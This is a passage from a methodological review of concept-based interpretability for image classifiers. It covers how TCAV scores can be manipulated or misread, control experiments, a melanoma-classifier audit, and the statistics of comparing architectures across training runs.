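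The bottleneck model in Zhang and colleagues' study is a type that builds its concept layer from CAV-like directions, so it also depends on example images. They measured changes in predictions on generated images where the two models had initially agreed, and did not alter the example images.

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) makes a much stronger claim, which doesn't hold up. Sridhar trained a bottleneck model on 15 bird species with a penalty meant to protect its concept layer, and reports that the smallest concept change needed to alter a prediction rose from 0.46 to over 4,200. The model's 312 concepts have values between 0 and 1, so no two lists of concept values can be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. Replacing one bird's list with that of a bird from another predicted class always changes the prediction, so the smallest sufficient change can't exceed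 17.7 for any such model that predicts at least two classes.

Explanations that consist of pictures can also be manipulated. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, studied networks that explain a prediction by showing similar parts of stored images. They replaced the stored bird images with cars, and the network still classified birds with 85% accuracy, but its explanations showed car parts.

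### Practical safeguards

The simplest precaution is to fix the example images before testing and publish a checksum for each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one pixel does. A second analyst can then confirm that they have the same images. Resizing or recompressing an image also changes its checksum, so the checksums should be calculated from the original files. Checksums can't reveal tampering that happened before they were calculated, a case that Brown and Kvinge explicitly include.

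To cover that case, someone else can collect a replacement set of positive examples from a different source, and the analyst can recompute the scores. A change as large as the one from 0.52 to 0.96 would be obvious. Smaller gaps are ambiguous, because unaltered sets also differ in their backgrounds and in where the concept appears. With three or more sets, the analyst can at least see whether one gives scores unlike the others. The negative examples need the same check, with every draw and score recorded.

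In a noise control, the analyst adds the same mild noise to the positive and negative images and repeats the test at each layer. If the score changes a lot, it is fragile, whether or not anyone has tampered with the images. At mixed3b, noise alone lowered the score by almost a third. A small change does not rule out tampering, because none of these studies tested whether noise exposes altered images, and an attacker who expects the control could prepare images that survive it.

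## Comparing two models by their concept scores

Two networks can get different scores for a concept that neither uses, even when the example images haven't been tampered with. Nicolson and colleagues seem to have produced such a case when they trained networks of the same design on different versions of their synthetic dataset, Elements.

### Red triangles

In the balanced version, every colour occurred with every shape. In the red-triangle version, red objects were always triangles, but triangles could also be green or blue.

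Only the network trained on the red-triangle version gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles". At face value, this means the network uses colour to recognise striped triangles.

Another possible explanation is that the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" are more similar in some networks than in others. They showed no positive similarity in the balanced network and slight positive similarity in the red-triangle network. In another version, where triangles also had to be red, they were nearly as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept.

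A short calculation shows how such an overlap raises the score. Suppose a layer represents red along a direction r and triangles along a direction t. The positive pictures for "red" contain four red objects of kinds that the dataset allows, so in the red-triangle version they show four red triangles. If the nine permitted pairs of colour and shape are equally common, a ninth of the objects in random pictures are red and a third are triangles. Leaving aside the other colours and shapes, the difference-of-means CAV for "red" is

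v = (1 − 1/9) r + (1 − 1/3) t = 0.89 r + 0.67 t

If the class output does not depend on colour, its rate of change is 0 along r and, say, 1 along t. The sensitivity to "red" is then 0.67 for every image, and the TCAV score is 1. A far smaller overlap could have the same effect, because the score counts only signs, so any positive t component gives a score of 1 when red itself has no effect. In the balanced version, red pictures contain no more triangles than random ones do, so the concept vector has no t component.

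Nicolson and colleagues inferred from the network's perfect accuracy on striped triangles that it probably doesn't use red. But this accuracy only shows that the network doesn't need red, since many of those triangles must have been green or blue. It could still use red without making mistakes, because every red object in the data is a triangle. Suppose a network gives an object 1 point for stripes, 1 for being a triangle and 0.4 for being red, and reports a striped triangle when the total exceeds 1.5. It would classify every object in the data correctly, even though red adds to the score.

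| Object | Occurs in the red-triangle data | Total if red counts | Total if red is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped green triangle | Yes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Striped red triangle | Yes | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Solid red triangle | Yes | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Striped green square | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Striped red square | No | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Both networks classify all five objects correctly, including the square left out of training, and differ only in the size of their outputs. Recolouring a striped green square red raises the output from 1.0 to 1.4 in one network and doesn't change it in the other. Nicolson and colleagues don't report a recolouring test. Overlapping vectors are enough to explain the high score for "red" and are the most likely explanation, but perfect accuracy can't rule out that colour really affects the output.

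The two networks differed in both their training and their example pictures. Testing both with the same balanced set of pictures of red squares, circles and triangles would separate these two effects.

### Pairs of networks with a known difference

Other researchers have built pairs of networks in which only one relies on a concept, to check whether the scores reflect this. The most favourable result comes from Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks onto photographs of scenes, then trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy to chance but did not lower the scene network's accuracy. Of the methods they compared, TCAV showed the largest difference between the two networks.

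They also trained ten scene networks on images with dogs in one scene class, two classes, and so on up to all ten. Dogs are a useful clue only when few scenes contain them. Differences in TCAV score correlated more closely than any other method's with the accuracy each network lost when the dogs were removed. However, the losses were 14 to 21 percentage points for networks with dogs in up to six scene classes, and close to zero for the other four. A method can therefore reach a high correlation by separating these two groups, without ranking the networks within either group.

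Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, used the same kind of images and got less encouraging results. A concept that a network ignores should score 0.5, but its scores were typically near 0 or 1 and flipped between them as the researchers resampled the examples. In a simpler test, a network told horizontal bars from vertical ones with 100% test accuracy. Colour carried no information about orientation, but its scores were still significant in two of the three layers, and the direction of its influence changed with depth.

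The two studies are compatible. Scores that flip between 0 and 1 can average close to 0.5, so a difference between networks may be right when it is based on many CAVs, even if it is wrong by half the scale when based on a single CAV per network. Yang and Kim averaged over the layers that passed a significance test. Schrouff and colleagues computed each contrast from a single CAV, and for one of their image networks they show the last layer, where a score may be forced to 0 or 1.

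It is harder to measure how much a model relies on a concept. De Santis and colleagues trained five networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with a coloured letter tag on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. Accuracy on test images with the wrong tags fell as the share of tagged training images rose, so the networks depended on the tags to different extents. Yet every network trained with tags had high TCAV scores for both the tags and the objects. A TCAV score can barely rise once nearly all images count as positive.

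In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on images of skin lesions. They trained one network with a microscope-lens artifact inserted into 40% of the melanoma images and another without the artifact. CAV-based importance differed only subtly and inconsistently between the two networks. They also tested the first network for a timestamp that appeared in no training image, increasing how often the timestamp and lens occurred together in the audit images. The timestamp's share of total importance should have been zero, but it varied between 0.5% and 11% with classifier CAVs and stayed at about 9% with difference-of-means CAVs.

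These figures are shares across 18 concepts and classes, not ordinary TCAV scores. Rane and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which measures how much of a layer's variation each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. The timestamp explained less than 1% of the variation by that measure.

### An audit of melanoma classifiers

In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues published a test of clinical concepts in seven melanoma classifiers. Six were trained on the ISIC 2020 collection, two copies each of ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and ViT-B/16. The seventh was a ResNet-50 trained on a smaller set with expert labels. The concepts were the seven features of a dermatologists' checklist, including pigmentation, vascular structures and blue-whitish veil.

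TCAV scores were computed at one middle layer and the last layer of each network, with concept vectors fitted by logistic regression on activations averaged over positions or tokens. Each concept had 20 runs, each with new positive and negative images, so the spread in scores included variation from the choice of positive images, which the usual procedure leaves out. A concept's effect was its average score minus the null score.

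To test whether TCAV could find a known answer, they trained 16 networks as positive controls, each to detect only one of four checklist features. They paired training images so that one had a high value of that feature and the other a low value, with similar values of the other six. TCAV passed a control if the right concept's score was both the highest and significant in at least six of eight settings, which combined two layers, two ways of choosing concept images and two groups of test lesions.

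TCAV passed 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 controls and none of the four ViT controls. An analyst comparing a ResNet-50 and a ViT that had both learned to detect pigmentation might therefore conclude that only the ResNet-50 uses it. The ViT controls may have failed because the CAV came from an average over tokens, while the output after the ViT's last block depends only on the classification token. Four of the eight settings used that block, and failures in those four would be enough to fail a control.

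TCAV passed an earlier positive control for the wrong reason. Rahman and colleagues had trained a network on images with the highest and lowest estimated values for blue-whitish veil. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in vascular structures. TCAV passed because its concept images came from the same estimates and had the same imbalance.

The negative control was a network trained on shuffled melanoma labels, which therefore had no real diagnosis to learn. Rahman and colleagues calculated

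ratio = (largest effect in the shuffled-label network) / (median of the largest effects in the seven melanoma networks)

ignoring the sign of each effect. They had set a limit of 0.25 in advance. The ratio for TCAV was 0.65 at the middle layers, 0.90 at the last layers and 0.83 for both together. If a typical melanoma network's largest effect at a middle layer were 0.40, corresponding to a score of 0.90 against a null of 0.50, the shuffled-label network's would be 0.26, a score of 0.76.

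Such scores are possible because the shuffled-label network started from ImageNet weights, so its layers still represented colours and textures. Its output depended on those layers, and the gradient was unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to every concept vector. The outputs varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.12 on real lesions, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma networks. But dividing every gradient by 20 doesn't change the sign of any directional derivative, so the TCAV score stays the same. At the last layers of the two convolutional architectures, where every run scores 0 or 1, the effect reaches 0.5 whenever all 20 CAVs give the same score.

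A significant score therefore shows only that the concept direction affects the output differently from random directions in the same network. To show that the network learned to use the concept for its task, an analyst also needs to know the scores of networks that haven't learned the task.

The exact ratios are less reliable than the general warning. Rahman and colleagues ran TCAV on only one shuffled-label network, and a ratio of largest effects doesn't show how many concepts were falsely significant. Their null runs also shared one fixed random set, and quirks of that set could have moved the null score away from 0.5.

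### What altered images showed

Rahman and colleagues also tested the networks without using concept vectors. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture, to generate images of skin lesions from seven numbers, one for each checklist feature. They raised one number from 0 to 1, kept the other six and the starting noise fixed, and measured the change in the networks' melanoma output. They also used linear regression to predict each network's output from estimated concept values in real images.

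| Method | Positive controls passed | Shuffled-label ratio | Rank correlation, same architecture | Rank correlation, different classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 11 of 16 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| TCAV with Captum's defaults | 0 of 3 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Generated images | 16 of 16 | 0.02 (0.47 rescaled) | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regression on real images | 16 of 16 | 0.03 (0.45 rescaled) | 0.98 | 0.65 |

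The rescaled ratios account for the shuffled-label network's small outputs. None of the methods met the 0.25 limit after rescaling, so the control doesn't show that TCAV is uniquely prone to false positives.

The rank correlations give more reason to doubt comparisons between models. Two copies of an architecture started from the same ImageNet weights and differed only in their seed, yet their TCAV results had a correlation of 0.32. Between different classifiers the correlation was 0.07, so one network's concept ranking was almost useless for predicting another's. Scores of 0 and 1 at the last layers probably lowered both figures, and two seeds per architecture give only a few same-architecture pairs.

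Generated images make models easier to compare, because every network receives the same input and the analyst doesn't have to match layers or tokens. Raising the pigmentation value increased the melanoma output in all 15 ISIC 2020 networks that Rahman and colleagues eventually tested, by 3.12 on average. It also increased the output in all six networks trained on another collection. After rescaling, the effect in the six main ISIC networks was about four times the average in 18 networks trained on shuffled labels. These results are good evidence that the networks trained on unshuffled labels share this response.

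The evidence that pigmentation alone causes it is weaker, because the pigmentation setting also changed other features and raised the estimated value for blue-whitish veil more than the value for pigmentation. Agreement between copies doesn't prove that a result is correct. The regression had the most stable results and ranked vascular structures first in all six main ISIC networks. But raising the vascular value in generated images changed the networks' outputs by only 0.29 on average.

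### A worked comparison

Suppose models A and B score 0.72 and 0.61 for stripes. Each score is an average over 20 draws of negative examples, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between draws. Suppose also that retraining either architecture gives scores with a standard deviation of 0.12. These figures are invented, though 0.05 is close to what Wenkmann and Garreau found for single runs on ResNet-50. There seems to be no published estimate of the standard deviation between retrained image classifiers.

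If the analyst ignores retraining, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.05²/20) = 0.016

and the gap of 0.11 is 7.0 standard errors, which looks conclusive. Including retraining gives

√(2 × (0.12² + 0.05²/20)) = 0.170

and the gap is only 0.65 standard errors. Two copies of the same architecture would differ by at least this much about half the time.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained in simulated grid worlds, separates variation between training runs from evaluation noise in the same way and calculates how many runs a paired comparison needs. Runs of two different architectures have no natural pairing, so the variance doubles:

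n = 2 × (0.12² + 0.05²/20) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.11² ≈ 19

This number of training runs per architecture gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.11 at the 5% significance level. The table shows why more negative draws can't replace training runs. The last column is calculated as if both standard deviations were known.

| Training runs per architecture | Negative draws per run | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Chance of detecting the gap |
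|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.170 | 0.65 | 10% |
| 1 | 500 | 0.170 | 0.65 | 10% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.076 | 1.44 | 30% |
| 19 | 1 | 0.042 | 2.61 | 74% |
| 19 | 20 | 0.039 | 2.81 | 80% |

Nineteen networks with one CAV each are far more informative than one network with 500 CAVs. Detecting a gap of 0.30 between two architectures' scores would require about three training runs per architecture, while a gap of 0.05 would require more than 90.

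The analyst also has to estimate the standard deviation of 0.12. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. If ten runs give a standard deviation of 0.12, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is 0.08 to 0.22, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from about 9 to about 62. Comparing small groups of runs can also mislead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), two groups of five runs of the same algorithm appeared to differ significantly, although only the seeds had changed.

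### A procedure for reporting comparisons

Each of these failures suggests a precaution:

1. Match the readouts. Average the activations over positions or patches in both networks, use difference-of-means CAVs, and leave out layers followed only by a linear output.
2. Show several layers from each network, with the null score and the spread at each. A single layer consistency score can go alongside the curves but can't replace them.
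3. Use the same positive, negative and class images for both networks. The positives should show the concept with varied companions, such as red squares as well as red triangles. Schrouff and colleagues count only images that a network classifies correctly. In a comparison, those would be the images that both networks get right.
4. Retrain both architectures several times, and treat the training run as the unit of analysis. Twenty CAVs from one network count as one observation of the architecture.
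5. Run the whole procedure on control networks of each architecture. A positive control shows whether the method can find the concept there at all, and several shuffled-label networks show what scores to expect when there is nothing to learn.
6. Compare signs and ranks before magnitudes. Suppose noise pulls every score in one network halfway to 0.5, so that 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 become 0.70, 0.60 and 0.35. The magnitudes change, but the order of the concepts and their side of the null do not.

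Comparing ranks or signs does not avoid the instability caused by retraining. The rank correlation between copies of the melanoma networks was 0.32, and retraining reversed signs in the electrocardiogram study. Ranks and signs are also less reliable when noise affects some concepts more than others.

If the signs agree and the analyst still wants to claim that one architecture relies on stripes more, changing the images gives better evidence than a larger score does. De Santis and colleagues' wrong tags were an easy way to do this. Predicting one network's concepts from another's activations can show whether both contain the concept, but not whether both use it.

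### With one trained copy of each model

Training two large networks 19 times each may cost more than the question is worth, and an outside auditor often can't retrain a model at all. Some claims don't require retraining. A hospital choosing between two finished melanoma classifiers will use those exact weights, so its choice doesn't depend on how much scores would vary across retrained copies. In the worked example, the hospital can say that model A scores higher than model B at these layers and with these images, by 7 standard errors. To say that A relies on the concept more, it would also need controls or altered images.

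A single copy can also refute a general claim. For example, the claim that every ResNet-50 trained on a dataset responds positively to a concept is false if one of those networks reliably responds negatively.

Concept scores from one trained network per architecture can't support general claims about the architectures. He et al. compared scores from GoogLeNet, ResNet50V2 and MobileNetV2 and suggested that different architectures inherently emphasise different features. Each score seems to come from one trained network, and if so, the differences could equally come from the training runs. The data do support the narrower claim that these three trained networks had different scores.
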